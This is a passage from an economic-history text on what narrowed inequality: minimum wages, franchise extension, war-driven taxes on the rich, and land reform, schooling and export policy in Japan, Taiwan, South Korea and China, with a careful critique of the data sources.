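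The size of the gain also depends on when economists measure it. Vogel (2025), in *The Race Between Education, Technology, and the Minimum Wage*, finds that the effect of a higher minimum wage on pay starts small and grows over three years, so a study of the first few months would understate it. Vogel also adds the minimum wage to Goldin and Katz's model. The minimum wage lost much of its purchasing power in the 1980s, which helps to explain the fall in the least educated workers' pay in that decade and some of the change in the college premium. The original model may therefore have attributed to education some of the effect of the minimum wage.

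American unemployment was below 4 per cent when the 1966 law took effect, so employers had few other people to hire. Job losses might well have been greater if unemployment had been higher, or if restaurants and nursing homes had had a cheap way to do without their staff.

### Votes

Elites in most Western countries gave poorer men the vote during the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, although this meant giving up power over taxation. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, explain this as a way of avoiding revolution. A government that faces unrest can calm people with handouts, but once the danger has passed it has no reason to continue them, and the poor know this. Extending the vote gives poorer men a say in future policy, so it works as a promise that the elite cannot easily break.

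Handouts may not be enough to prevent a revolution, as an invented example shows. Over twenty years, the poor are organized well enough to threaten revolt in only two. The rich can hand over at most 10 coins a year and do so only under threat, so the poor expect 20 coins. They revolt because a revolt would bring them 50. If they had the vote, they could tax the rich 5 coins a year and collect 100. The rich would lose much more this way than through handouts, but they might lose everything in a revolution. If the poor could threaten revolt every other year, handouts would also add up to 100 coins, and the rich could keep the vote to themselves. Occasional unrest therefore favors democracy more than frequent unrest does.

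Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of democratization implies a Kuznets curve. Industrialization raises inequality and brings workers together in cities, where they can organize. The resulting unrest leads to a wider franchise, and the new voters choose policies that reduce inequality. An older view, associated with the political scientist Seymour Martin Lipset, treated democracy as a steady consequence of growth. *Democracy, Democratization, Institutions, and Inequality* (2025) contrasts this view with Acemoglu and Robinson's, in which the outcome depends on existing institutions and on how inequality affects elites' strategies.

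Good evidence links unrest to reform. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck studied the Swing riots of 1830 and 1831, in which English farm laborers destroyed threshing machines. They found that constituencies with more riots within ten kilometers were more likely to elect politicians who favored reform in 1831, and Parliament passed the Great Reform Act the next year. This shows that frightened elites will share power, but not that they will share it with the poor, because the act mainly gave the vote to middle-class men.

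The link between votes and equality is weaker. Most British men had the vote after 1884, but in Kuznets's figures the top 5 per cent's share of income fell by only three percentage points between 1880 and the First World War, and the large drop came later. Sweden became more equal between 1870 and 1900, before the reform of 1909 gave nearly all men the vote. Acemoglu, Robinson and two co-authors later compared countries that became democratic with others and found that democracies collected more tax as a share of national income but did not reliably become more equal. Governments may have spent much of the money in ways that helped the middle class most, or the benefits may have taken too long to appear in the data.

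### Taxes on the rich

The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that steep taxes on the rich usually followed war rather than the extension of the vote. In *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010), they argue that governments that drafted millions of men faced demands to make the wealthy pay more, so that the sacrifice would be shared more fairly. The top rate of American income tax rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918. Democracies at peace taxed the rich only lightly. Britain's estate duty of 1894, for example, took at most 8 per cent.

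Russell Sage Foundation's *The Conscription of Wealth* describes research that began with eight countries in the First World War. The researchers then extended it over a longer period and read parliamentary debates and newspapers to see what arguments people used. According to Michigan Radio (2015), the wider study covers two centuries of tax data from 20 countries. Democracies in the study rarely imposed very high taxes on the rich, and when they did, it was almost always during a mass war.

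Scheve and Stasavage attribute the pattern to people's ideas of fairness. New Rambler Review's *Taxation as Compensation* describes two familiar arguments that they examine. One is that a fair system treats everyone equally, which favors a flat rate. The other is that the rich can afford to pay more, because an extra dollar matters less to someone earning $10 million than to someone earning $10,000. War made a third argument persuasive, that the rich owed compensation because the state had conscripted other people's sons. EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich*, a review of their book, adds that supporters of progressive taxes were on the defensive as memories of the wars faded. Scheve and Stasavage found little evidence that governments raised taxes on the rich in response to democratization or growing inequality.

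However, countries at war also borrow heavily, expand their tax offices and bargain with unions, and any of these could raise taxes without a change in ideas of fairness. Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, therefore objects that comparisons of national tax rates cannot isolate the mechanism. Dorr and Shin (2021), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, add that the rich have reason to resist higher taxes because they expect the war to destroy some of their wealth. In their data on up to 18 countries from the late nineteenth century onwards, mass war led to heavier taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent them.

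Votes may also matter without war. Scheve and Stasavage measure how heavily governments taxed the rich, while Acemoglu and Robinson study redistribution in general, which includes schools, pensions and poor relief paid for by ordinary taxes. Both could be right if voters won public services in peacetime and steep taxes on the rich only in wartime.

It is harder to say how much those taxes reduced inequality. Most long series of top income shares measure income before tax, so a tax does not lower them at once, but it can lower them later by shrinking fortunes. An estate of 1,000 coins that earns 5 per cent brings its owner 50 coins a year. After an inheritance tax of 40 per cent, the heir owns 600 coins and receives 30 a year. High top income tax rates have the same effect more slowly, by leaving the rich less to save. The fall in British incomes from capital fits this explanation, though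 war, inflation and rent controls also reduced those incomes. The German tax records, however, show no consistent link between top rates and top income shares.

### Policies that raised the price of labor and policies that moved income directly

Schooling, unions, wage controls and minimum wages narrowed inequality by changing what employers paid for work. Taxes took income or wealth that people already had. The right to vote changed who chose the other policies.

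| Policy | How it narrowed inequality | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Schooling | Made less-educated workers scarcer | Employers hiring both kinds of worker |
| Unions | Raised pay, most of all for the less educated | Legal protection and costly strikes |
| Wartime wage controls | Limited pay differences | Emergency powers and a shortage of workers |
| Minimum wages | Raised the lowest pay | Employers keeping their staff at the higher wage |
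| Taxes on high incomes and estates | Moved income and shrank fortunes | Political support, which mass war increased |
| Votes | Gave poorer people influence over policy | Elites' fear of unrest |

The first four policies explain much of what happened to wages, but they could do little about income from dividends and rents unless higher pay came out of profits. The national estimates by Farber and colleagues suggest that some of the higher pay did. Estate taxes applied directly to large fortunes.

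But unions campaigned for higher top tax rates as well as higher pay, and governments conceded the steepest rates when they needed millions of soldiers. Ordinary people had bargaining power over taxes for some of the same reasons they had it over wages.

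## Inequality records from Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and China

East Asia industrialized later and much faster than the West. Average real income in Japan rose sixfold between 1955 and 1973, and Taiwan and South Korea began growing rapidly in the 1960s. Many economists saw the region as an exception to the Kuznets curve because inequality there seemed to stay low, or even fall, while millions of people left farming. The national records only partly support this view and differ a good deal from one another.

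### Japan

Japan's records cover its industrialization almost from the beginning. Most historians date the start to 1886, and the government introduced an income tax in 1887, about 25 years before the United States or France had a comparable one. Moriguchi and Saez (2010) used the tax records to estimate top income shares in *The Evolution of Income Concentration in Japan, 1886–2005*.

From 1886 to 1938, the richest 1 per cent of adults in Japan received between 14 and 20 per cent of all income. Their share fell from 20 per cent in 1938 to 6.4 per cent in 1945, then stayed near 8 per cent for the rest of the century. More than half of the loss fell on the richest 0.1 per cent, whose share dropped from 9.2 to 1.9 per cent. The war had little effect on the 4 per cent of adults just below the top 1 per cent.

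The main cause was a collapse in income from property. Until 1937, rents, interest and dividends supplied about half of the top 1 per cent's income, but just after the war almost all of it came from unincorporated businesses. Prices rose by 5,300 per cent between 1944 and 1948, which wiped out the value of bonds and savings. Between 1936 and 1949, the estates of the richest one in ten thousand people who died shrank by a factor of 140 after inflation. Moriguchi and Saez call the war a historical accident and credit the reforms of the American occupation with preventing large fortunes from building up again.

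Estimates of Japan's Gini coefficient rise sharply from 1890 to 1940. There are none for the years between 1940 and 1955, and we can't compare the figures before and after the gap because they come from different kinds of source. After the war, the Gini peaked around 1960, declined, levelled off in the 1970s and rose again from the 1980s.

Japanese inequality rose for fifty years and was much lower afterwards, which could be drawn as a Kuznets curve, but the timing does not fit Kuznets's explanation. Farming employed 42 per cent of Japanese workers in 1940 and 44 per cent in 1950, so the movement out of farming had stopped when the top share collapsed. Between 1950 and 1973, farming's share of workers fell to 16 per cent, and the top share hardly changed. Migration to the cities may still explain some of the decline in the Gini after 1960, which top shares would not capture.

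The tax records probably understate top incomes after the war, because they omit most interest from 1947 and a large part of dividends from 1965. These omissions are unlikely to explain the whole fall, because the largest estates were still smaller in 2005 than in 1936, although output per person had grown tenfold.

Japan has also had low inequality before taxes and transfers. In the late 1980s, the Gini for household income was 0.317 in Japan and 0.439 in Sweden before taxes and transfers, and about 0.30 and 0.28 after them. If AI lowered the value of work, Japan's kind of equality would be more directly exposed than equality achieved through redistribution. Japan's equality has already weakened somewhat. The top 1 per cent's share of income rose from 7.3 per cent in 1995 to 9.2 per cent in 2005, its highest level since the war, and *Top Wage Incomes in Japan, 1951-2005* reports a steady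 rise over the same decade in the share of wages going to the top 1 per cent of earners.

### Taiwan

Taiwan is the standard example of a country that became more equal as it industrialized. *Equalization Effects of the Expansion of Labor-Intensive Exports* (Chu, 2001) lists these figures for household income.

| Year | Gini coefficient | Income of the richest fifth as a multiple of the poorest fifth's |
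|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 0.558 | 20.5 |
| 1959 | 0.440 | 9.0 |
| 1964 | 0.321 | 5.3 |
| 1968 | 0.326 | 5.3 |
| 1970 | 0.294 | 4.6 |
| 1980 | 0.277 | 4.2 |
| 1993 | 0.316 | 5.4 |

More than four-fifths of the fall in Taiwan's inequality between 1953 and 1980 came before 1964, when the government began regular surveys. Chu says the figures for 1953 and 1959 come from "small samples of dubious quality" and are not directly comparable with the rest.

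The ownership of property in Taiwan is another reason to doubt the 1953 figure. After Japanese rule ended in 1945, the Nationalist government took over everything the Japanese had owned, and the state became the largest landlord and the largest capitalist. By 1953 it had also finished a land reform. It is hard to see which private owners could have had enough income to make Taiwan more unequal than England in 1759. Chu believes that inequality probably did fall between 1953 and 1964, but from an already low level.

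The surveys after 1964 are much better, but they also have a break. At the end of the 1960s the city of Taipei began to run its own survey, and the sharpest drop in the later series, from 0.326 to 0.294, came between 1968 and 1970. The timing matters for a well-known argument about Taiwan. *Growth and the Family Distribution of Income by Factor Components* (Fei, Ranis and Kuo, 1975) had asked whether inequality must get worse before it gets better. Their later book, *Growth with Equity*, treated 1968 as the turning point at which Taiwan ran out of surplus labor.

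The World Bank had paid for the research, and its staff were unhappy with the result. A 1980 internal evaluation in the World Bank's *Growth, Employment and Size Distribution of Income* file suggests that the abrupt changes around 1968 may have come from the change of survey. Researchers who later analyzed the individual household records found little sign of a break in that year. The evaluators were most critical of the book's division of inequality into parts due to wages, farming and property, which used averages for tenths of the population and gave very misleading results. They considered the error in the overall Gini much less serious. Fields (1982), in *Growth and Distribution in the Market Economies of East Asia*, also found the breakdown flawed, but accepted that unequal pay contributed most to inequality in Taiwan.

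Another problem is that the surveys measured each household's total income, whatever its size, so a household of eight with four modest wages looks richer than a couple with one good wage. When Kuznets adjusted the Taiwanese figures for household size in the late 1970s, he found that inequality had risen slightly between 1964 and 1972 instead of falling. Chu thinks Kuznets's method was unreliable because it still ranked households by total income. Chu calculates that differences between households of different sizes account for about 40 per cent of the fall in inequality from 1966 to 1972, and inequality among households of the same size accounts for the rest.

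Changes in who lives with whom may also explain part of the rise after 1980. Suppose two people earn 10 coins each and two others earn 30 each. If each high earner lives with a low earner, both households have 40 coins and the household Gini is zero. If the high earners live together and the low earners live together, one household has 60 coins and the other has 20, and the Gini is 0.25, though nobody's pay has changed. In Taiwan, more wives took jobs and more old people lived apart from their children. Chu found no trend in inequality among individual earners from 1976 to 1993, and cited estimates that the Gini for income per person was 0.322 in 1980 and 0.324 in 1992.

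The best evidence that Taiwan became more equal therefore comes from data on individual workers. Between 1966 and 1976, the standard deviation of pay across groups of workers fell from 74 to 47 per cent of average pay, mainly because an extra year of schooling added less to pay.

Even Taiwan's falling inequality does not contradict the Kuznets curve. By 1965, 51 per cent of Taiwanese workers had jobs outside farming and other primary industries. In Kuznets's arithmetic, if those jobs pay twice as much as farming, inequality peaks when 41 per cent of people have left farming, so the good surveys began after the expected peak. The same arithmetic gives a 0.034 fall in the Gini as the share outside farming rose to 67 per cent in 1974, and the recorded Gini fell by the same amount between 1964 and 1974. But the match is a coincidence, because most of the actual fall came from incomes becoming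 more equal among households outside farming, which the two-wage arithmetic leaves out.

Taiwan remains fairly equal, with an official Gini of about 0.33 according to Su, Chu and colleagues (2022), who note that critics question the survey figures. Income surveys also miss most of the gains from rising land prices. In the early 1990s, the richest 3 per cent of families owned 27 per cent of the land, according to Taiwan Review's *Discontent With a Growing Wealth Gap* (1994).

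### South Korea

South Korea's output per person rose from 106 dollars in 1965 to 8,220 dollars in 1993, in the prices of each year. *Growth Policy and Inequality in Developing Asia* (Lee, Lee and Park, 2012) gives three series of Gini coefficients. None starts before 1965 because no reliable data exist until 1964.

| Year | Ahn's estimates | Official figures to 1993 | Statistical service, from 1990 |
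|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 0.337 | 0.344 | |
| 1970 | 0.313 | 0.332 | |
| 1976 | 0.390 | 0.391 | |
| 1986 | 0.377 | 0.337 | |
| 1990 | 0.402 | 0.332 | 0.256 |
| 1993 | 0.380 | 0.310 | 0.250 |
| 1998 | | | 0.285 |
| 2010 | | | 0.289 |

In 1990, Korea's Gini was 0.256, 0.332 or 0.402, depending on the series. This spread is wider than the change over time within any one series. Both older series show inequality falling in the late 1960s and rising in the 1970s. After that, the official figures fell steadily, while Ahn's rose to 0.413 in 1989, an increase Ahn attributes largely to soaring property prices. Ahn's estimates also jump from 0.347 in 1981 to 0.377 in 1982, at the point where one version of the series replaces another.

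The disagreement matters most for the years after 1987, when Korea looks like a test of Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that unrest brings democracy and democracy brings redistribution. In the second half of 1987, 1.26 million people took part in 3,749 strikes. An elected government replaced the military-led regime and introduced a minimum wage and a national pension for private-sector workers. Inequality then fell in the official series, but in Ahn's it rose for two years and by 1993 was back at its 1987 level.

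The change after the Asian financial crisis is clearer because a single series covers it. Unemployment reached 7 per cent in 1998, and the Gini rose from 0.257 to 0.285 in one year. Output grew by 9.5 per cent in 1999, but inequality stayed above its earlier level through 2010. Lee and colleagues date the worsening to the restructuring that followed the crisis, which included making it easier for firms to dismiss workers. The timing fits this explanation, but globalization and new technology could have had similar effects in the same years.

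### China

China comes closest to the upside-down U. Its Gini rose after the government began introducing markets, peaked in 2008 and then declined. Ravallion and Chen nevertheless reject the idea that this is a Kuznets curve. The table's third column shows average urban income as a multiple of average rural income, adjusted for the higher cost of living in cities.

| Year | Share of people in cities | Urban income as a multiple of rural | Gini coefficient |
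|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 20% | 1.89 | 0.282 |
| 1984 | 22% | 1.45 | 0.264 |
| 1994 | 30% | 2.13 | 0.380 |
| 1997 | 33% | 1.82 | 0.354 |
| 2008 | 47% | 2.54 | 0.430 |
| 2014 | 54% | 2.13 | 0.394 |

Inequality in China fell in three separate periods. The fall after 1994 could reasonably have led an economist in the late 1990s to conclude that inequality had peaked, but a few years later it was higher than ever.

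To find out how much of this path came from people moving to cities, Ravallion and Chen used a measure called the mean log deviation. For each person, it takes the logarithm of average income divided by that person's income, and then averages the results. It is zero when all incomes are equal. Unlike the Gini, it divides exactly into inequality within cities, inequality within the countryside, and the gap between the two. If people move to the cities and nothing else changes, then:

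Change in inequality per unit rise in the urban share = (urban inequality − rural inequality) + (urban mean − rural mean) / national mean − ln(urban mean / rural mean)

In 2000, inequality on this measure was 0.170 in China's cities and 0.222 in its countryside, so the first part is −0.052. Average incomes were $5.61 a day in the cities, $2.76 in the countryside and $3.79 nationally, so the rest is 0.752 − 0.709, or 0.043. The total is about −0.01, so moving a tenth of China's population from the countryside to cities would have lowered national inequality by about 0.001, from 0.264.

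The effect is so small because China's cities were less unequal than its countryside, whereas Kuznets assumed the opposite. Ravallion and Chen added up the yearly effects from 1981 onwards, and the running total stayed almost flat until the late 1990s and then fell gradually. Actual inequality on this measure rose from 0.13 in 1981 to 0.33 in 2008.

The gap between urban and rural incomes explains much more. When Ravallion and Chen held the gap at its 1981 level in their statistical analysis, both the 1994 and the 2008 turning points disappeared. Each of the three falls in inequality coincided with a policy that helped farmers: the return from collective to family farming, higher state prices for grain in the mid-1990s, and the abolition of farm taxes by 2006. Abolishing the taxes was worth about 17 per cent of income to the poorest 6 per cent of rural people. Ravallion and Chen acknowledge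 that the causes are difficult to prove, and three cases are limited evidence.

They also found some support for Lewis's model, because the wages of farm laborers and rural migrants began to rise quickly in the early to mid-2000s, as they would if surplus labor were running out. If this helped cause the latest fall in inequality, that fall depended on employers needing more workers.

Chinese surveys probably miss much of the income of the rich. Estimates that use tax records give the poorer half of the population 15 per cent of income, compared with 23 per cent in the surveys, but both sources put the turning points at about the same dates. A redesign of the survey in 2013 makes the last two years of the series, which ends in 2014, harder to compare with earlier ones. Ravallion and Chen warned in 2021 that inequality could start to rise again without continued help for rural areas.

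### The claim of growth with equity

A 1993 World Bank study of eight fast-growing Asian economies (Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia) popularized the idea that they had combined growth with equity. In *Inequality and Growth Reconsidered* (1995), Birdsall, Ross and Sabot disputed the conventional view that a developing country has to choose between growth and equality, since these economies had grown quickly for three decades with low and apparently declining inequality. Their statistical comparison of countries also gave results consistent with low inequality itself having helped East Asia to grow.

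Jomo (2006) replied in *Growth with Equity in East Asia?* that the claim "may be exaggerated, if not erroneous", particularly for the years after 1990. Taiwan's Gini rose from 0.277 in 1980 to 0.345 in 2002, and China's growth made it much less equal. The label never fit all eight economies. Malaysia's Gini was about 0.51 in 1970 and Thailand's was 0.50 in the mid-1980s, both higher than any in Ravallion and Chen's figures for China.

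Jomo's evidence is uneven too. The Taiwanese figures are for households, so changes in who lives together explain at least part of the increase in inequality up to the early 1990s. For South Korea, Jomo reports a rise from 0.312 in 1993 to 0.32 in 2000, which is too small to mean much in data of this quality.

Separating low inequality from falling inequality resolves some of the disagreement. South Korea had fairly low inequality throughout its fastest growth, with no lasting trend. Taiwan's inequality was low by 1964 and fell a little further. In Japan, the top share was low from 1945 and stayed low through the boom. The case for growth with equity is strong if it means that these three grew very fast without becoming much more unequal, but weaker if it means that growth made them equal, because most of their equality came before the fastest growth.

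Taiwan and South Korea were unusually equal when their postwar industrialization began, because both had redistributed land within a few years of 1945 and the Korean War had destroyed much of the industrial property that might have made a few families rich. Their experience is therefore less useful for forecasting an AI transition in a country such as the United States, where wealth is already distributed very unequally.

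Inequality can rise quickly even from an equal start. In the early 1980s, China's collective farms divided their land quite evenly among families and the national Gini was below 0.30, but it passed 0.40 within twenty years. *Income Distribution* (Birdsall 2007), a review, finds that inequality is more likely to hold back growth in poor countries and where the Gini is 0.45 or more, which narrows the claim that equality helps growth. By that standard, South Korea in 1965 was equal enough to avoid the damage, but making it more equal might not have sped up its growth.

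Whether an outcome counts as good also depends on the measure. Fields points out that a country can double its well-paid jobs and still have a rising Gini, and argues that anyone worried mainly about hunger and disease should look at what the poor earn. After inflation, average rural income in China rose from $1.00 a day in 1981 to $8.82 in 2014, while the Gini rose from 0.28 to 0.39.

Rapid industrialization need not bring a large increase in inequality, since South Korea and Taiwan avoided one at least from the mid-1960s. But the four national records can't establish how inequality usually changes during industrialization, partly because the South Korean and Taiwanese surveys began when it was already under way. The four cases also aren't independent. Taiwan and South Korea were both Japanese colonies until 1945, received American aid, redistributed land, expanded schooling and built factories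 that exported labor-intensive goods, so their similar results amount to little more than one observation. China differed from them in its size, its politics and its restrictions on moving to the cities, and any of these could explain why its inequality rose.

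## Studies of East Asian land reform, schooling and export policy

Taiwan and South Korea adopted so many of the same policies that we can't tell from their national records which ones mattered. Comparing places within each country works better, because the same reform changed some townships or counties far more than others. The effects on growth and equality also need to be studied separately, because giving a tenant the landlord's field makes the two of them more equal even if the field yields no more rice.

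### Land reform in Taiwan

In 1932, when Japan ruled Taiwan, about 2 per cent of farm families owned 36 per cent of the farmland, according to Kawano's *Socio-Economic Significance of Land Reform in Southeast Asian Countries*. Tenants usually paid about half their rice crop in rent. Rents rose after the war, averaging 56.8 per cent of the harvest in a 1948 survey cited in Kim and Wang's *Land Reform in Taiwan, 1950-1961* (2024). The Nationalist government responded with three measures.

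| Measure | Farmland | Households | Terms for the farmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent cap, 1949 | 248,300 hectares | 302,000 | Rent of at most 37.5% of the annual yield, with a written lease |
| Sale of public land, from 1951 | About 76,000 hectares | 139,688 | A price of 2.5 years' harvest, in instalments |
| Land-to-the-tiller law, 1953 | About 139,000 hectares | 194,823 | A price far below market value, in instalments |

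Most of the public land had belonged to Japanese sugar companies and settlers. The 1953 law instead broke up private estates. A landlord could keep about three hectares of average rice paddy, and the government bought the rest and sold it to the tenants who farmed it. Between 1950 and 1961, the share of households that owned all the land they farmed doubled from 32 to 64 per cent in the median township.

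Rice yields rose by more than 40 per cent over the same years, and many historians credited much of the increase to land reform. Kim and Wang tested this by comparing about 250 townships. The townships where more private land changed hands already had less farming and better access to railways and towns, so a simple comparison would mislead. They instead used measures of exposure to the reform that had little to do with how a township was developing. For the public land, they used the share of land that Japanese owners had held in 1941. For the 1953 law, they compared the land in estates of three to five hectares, which the law could affect, with the land in estates of two to three hectares, which it could not. Before the reforms, townships that scored high and low on these measures had seen similar changes in tenancy, population and rice yields.

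In the average township, the government sold public land amounting to 8 per cent of the farmland. This raised rice yields by about 6 per cent, at most a sixth of their growth over the decade, probably because farmers on sugar company land had been required to grow cane, which occupies a field for a year and a half. Once they owned the land, they planted a second crop of rice instead, and the extra ploughing and manure probably improved the first crop as well. Farming now paid better, so fewer people left it than in other townships.

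The land-to-the-tiller law had no measurable effect on yields. Private tenants had not been tied to the sugar company, so owning their fields gave them no new choice of crops. Kim and Wang estimate that the law also cut the median farm in the average township by 0.3 hectares, from about 0.5. They calculate that the remaining plot could not have fed one adult, but they multiplied the weight of the harvest by the calorie content of cooked rice. Uncooked rice has nearly three times as many calories per kilogram, so the plot could probably have fed one or two adults, though not a family.

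Where the law transferred more land, more women went into manufacturing, many of them into textiles, while men's work hardly changed. Kim and Wang think families regarded men as the main earners, so women left first when a farm became too small to need everyone. The employment result is less secure than the one on yields. The law's effect on total industrial employment was not statistically significant, and the link with employment disappeared when Kim and Wang added all their control variables. The shift into manufacturing also can't explain Taiwan's industrialization, since industry's share of jobs in the average township rose by only about 1.5 percentage points in the 1950s.

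Other changes seem to have mattered more for yields. Farmers nearly doubled their use of chemical fertilizer per hectare between 1950 and 1961, with help from American aid, and adopted a new rice variety that had yielded 10 to 20 per cent more in trials. Huang (2015), in *Taiwan’s Exaggerated Land Reform, and the Related Ideological Struggle*, adds that farm output had been growing since 1910 and, after the damage of the war, returned to its long-run trend only around 1960. Mao and Schive, in *Agricultural and Industrial Development in Taiwan*, report that irrigation, research stations and better seed had already raised rice yields from 1,435 to 2,217 kilograms per hectare in the 1920s and 1930s.

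Industry was also growing before the 1953 law. Huang reports that industrial production quadrupled between 1946 and 1952, as local businesses recovered and manufacturers fled from mainland China to Taiwan.

### What Taiwan's reforms did to rents and wealth

The rent cap is the clearest case of a policy that could reduce inequality without adding to growth. A tenant paying the average rent of 1948 kept 43 sacks from a harvest of 100. Under the cap the tenant kept 62.5, or 45 per cent more, while the landlord's income from the field fell by a third. A tenant who had paid 50 per cent, the usual rent for paddy under Japanese rule, would have kept 25 per cent more.

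Mao and Schive say that the rent cap also led tenants to produce more, but this is doubtful. Taiwanese rents were usually a fixed quantity of grain, so tenants already kept any extra grain they grew, and lowering the rent did not change their reward for extra work. Huang cites research that found the cap did not improve efficiency, and other research suggesting that it reduced efficiency because good farmers could no longer outbid weaker ones for land.

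The sales transferred wealth as well as income. A buyer of public land paid 2.5 years' harvest over ten years, or a quarter of the crop each year. This was less than the capped rent, and the family owned the field after the last payment. Chiang, Fan and Hsu (2025), in *A Taste of Communists’ Own Medicine*, estimate that buyers under the 1953 law paid about 32 per cent of the market price, and so gained about 68 per cent of the land's value. The landlord received bonds and shares in state companies, which the government had overvalued and which were hard to sell.

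Not all the landowners who lost land were rich. Kim and Wang note that nearly 100,000 of the 143,568 chia transferred under the 1953 law (a chia is 0.97 hectares) had belonged to about 87,000 joint owners, such as relatives who shared a field. They lost little more than a hectare each on average. Taiwan Today's *Land-to-the-tiller program transformed Taiwan* (2009) claims that the reform significantly narrowed the gap between rich and poor. This is probably true within villages, but Kim and Wang measured ownership, yields and occupations, not household incomes, so their results don't show how much the gap narrowed.

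Other evidence suggests the effect on national inequality was limited. Huang calculates that the 1953 law reached only a fifth of private farmland. Former tenants usually received less than a hectare, and Huang argues that farm families' living standards rose mainly because their children found work outside farming. The government also did much less about urban land. As cities grew, urban landowners kept most of the increase in land values, which helps explain why land ownership was so unequal again by the 1990s.

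It is unclear what became of the old landlords. According to an official account from the 1960s in Taiwan Today, most of them became merchants and industrialists, and one said that a textile shop earned more than the 30 hectares he had sold. But Kim and Wang cite research finding that prewar local elites, not the landlords the government had compensated, dominated the boards of the privatized companies after 1954.

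### Land reform in South Korea and Japan

In South Korea, tenants farmed about 60 per cent of the land before the reform. The American military government first sold them land that Japanese owners had left behind. A 1950 act then required absentee landlords to sell all their farmland and limited other households to about three hectares. Buyers paid 30 per cent of a year's harvest annually for five years. Many landlords sold their land privately instead of waiting for the government to redistribute it. *Land Reform in Korea* (Park 2013) cites an estimate that tenants bought 643,000 hectares in ordinary purchases between 1946 and 1955, twice as much as the government distributed.

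Kim and Lee (2025), in *Land Reform, Agricultural Productivity, and Human Capital Accumulation*, compared 125 counties. Where the share of tenant land had been ten percentage points higher, rice yields grew by about five percentage points more between 1933 and 1960. They attribute this to the form of rent, since Korean tenants usually handed over half their crop. For example, a farmer might be willing to spend an extra day weeding if it earned him at least 6 kilograms of rice. If the weeding would add 10 kilograms, an owner would do it, but a tenant who keeps only 5 would not. Economists call this loss Marshallian inefficiency.

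In Kim and Lee's model of the Korean economy, ending sharecropping contracts that left tenants half the crop raises output per hectare by 9 per cent. If tenants had already kept 80 per cent, the reform would have lowered output, because its three-hectare limit held back the best farmers. Taiwan's private land reform may have failed to raise yields partly because tenants there paid fixed rents and so already kept all of any extra crop.

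Park doubts that the Korean reform did much for farm output. Landlords had spent about 20 per cent of the annual harvest on seed, fertilizer and other investment, and the new owners were too poor to replace it. Rice output grew by 3.7 per cent a year in the 1930s and by 2.7 per cent from 1957 to 1969. But national growth rates cannot isolate the effect of the reform, because cheap American grain was also discouraging Korean farmers after 1955. Kim and Lee's comparison of counties isolates it better, though it covers 27 years that included two wars, and counties with many tenants may have caught up for other reasons.

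The effect on farm incomes is much less doubtful. Park reports an estimate that the reform cut the incomes of the top 4 per cent of farmers by 80 per cent and raised those of the bottom 80 per cent by 20 to 30 per cent. The estimate assumes output stayed the same, so the dispute over yields doesn't affect it.

Landlords lost far more than the law intended. It promised them bonds worth one and a half years' harvest, but the government paid late, in cash, at an official grain price well below the market price, while prices in Seoul rose about 25-fold between 1950 and 1953. By one estimate, landlords received a quarter of what the law had promised, and many sold their bonds early for less than that. Much of the difference went to the state and some to a new group of industrialists. The government accepted the bonds as payment for factories that Japanese owners had left behind, so entrepreneurs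 bought them cheaply from landlords who needed money. The head of the Doosan company used bonds bought at 30 per cent of their face value to help pay for a brewery. Bonds eventually covered about 43 per cent of the price of the companies sold. The reform spread the ownership of farmland, but it also helped a few families acquire the country's factories.

Japan's reform was just as thorough. Between 1947 and 1949, under American occupation, the government transferred about 38 per cent of farmland, and the tenanted share fell from 45.9 to 9.9 per cent, according to Chiang and colleagues. The government fixed the price in yen, and because consumer prices rose more than sevenfold in 1946 and doubled again in 1947, buyers paid very little in real terms. The reform can't explain the collapse in Japan's top income share, which had already happened by 1945, but it probably reduced inequality within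 villages.

### Schooling and the price of skill

Land reform may also have affected the next generation. School enrollment in South Korea grew extremely quickly, as Park's figures show.

| Students in thousands | 1935 | 1945 | 1955 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary school | 717 | 1,366 | 2,877 | 4,422 |
| High school | 34 | 89 | 749 | 1,030 |
| University | 3 | 8 | 79 | 127 |

Kim and Lee think landless families had been too poor to send their children to school. In their model, the reform more than triples these families' incomes, and the share of their children in primary school rises from 0.4 to 21 per cent. Among landowners who had lived mainly on rents, incomes fall by 21 per cent and primary enrollment drops from 42 to 33 per cent. In the model, the reform accounts for 35 per cent of the overall rise in primary enrollment by 1960.

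The county data imply a smaller effect than the model does. Ten percentage points more tenant land was associated with a gain of 0.3 to 1 point in primary enrollment, and only one of the three estimates was even weakly significant. A county with the average amount of tenant land would have gained roughly 2 to 6 points more than a county with none, while average enrollment rose by 39 points. The county comparison misses any benefit that reached all counties equally, but the model's figure rests on its assumptions about what kept poor children out of school. Elementary enrollment had already nearly doubled in the ten years before 1945, so the expansion did not begin with land reform. In Taiwan, Kim and Wang found no effect on education in the townships where the land changed hands, but some effect in neighboring ones.

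The effect on secondary schools was more consistent. Secondary enrollment was 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points higher where the share of tenant land was ten points higher. The national average had reached 23 per cent by 1955. Landlords also had a reason to found schools, because the Korean government paid educational foundations three years' harvest for their land instead of one and a half. Park describes landlords who turned their estates into private schools to protect their wealth and social position.

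As in the American high school era, more schooling made educated workers less scarce. They had been very scarce under Japanese rule, when fewer than 2 per cent of Korean children attended secondary school. Because education was so rare, it was worth a great deal to the few families who could afford it. Kim and Lee cite a study of the Korean finance industry between 1922 and 1944, which found that six years of primary schooling raised pay by 90 per cent and three years of secondary schooling by 60 per cent.

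The clearest evidence that the schooling premium fell is Chu's finding that an extra year of schooling added less to pay in Taiwan in 1976 than in 1966. A growing supply of educated workers would produce this result. But employers in Taiwan were also hiring large numbers of people with little schooling in those years, which would narrow the same gap by raising pay at the bottom, so the decline cannot be attributed entirely to the spread of schooling.

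### Exports and the demand for less-skilled workers

Much of that hiring was in factories that exported clothing, textiles and other goods that needed many workers and little machinery. A shirt factory that sells only at home has to cut its prices once most people have enough shirts, and it soon stops hiring, whereas one that sells abroad can keep hiring until it runs out of willing workers. In Taiwan, trade rose from an average of 24.6 per cent of national output in the 1950s to 101 per cent in the 1980s, according to Mao and Schive. The farm workforce peaked at about 1.6 million around 1965 and fell to 1.15 million by 1982, as workers moved into industry.

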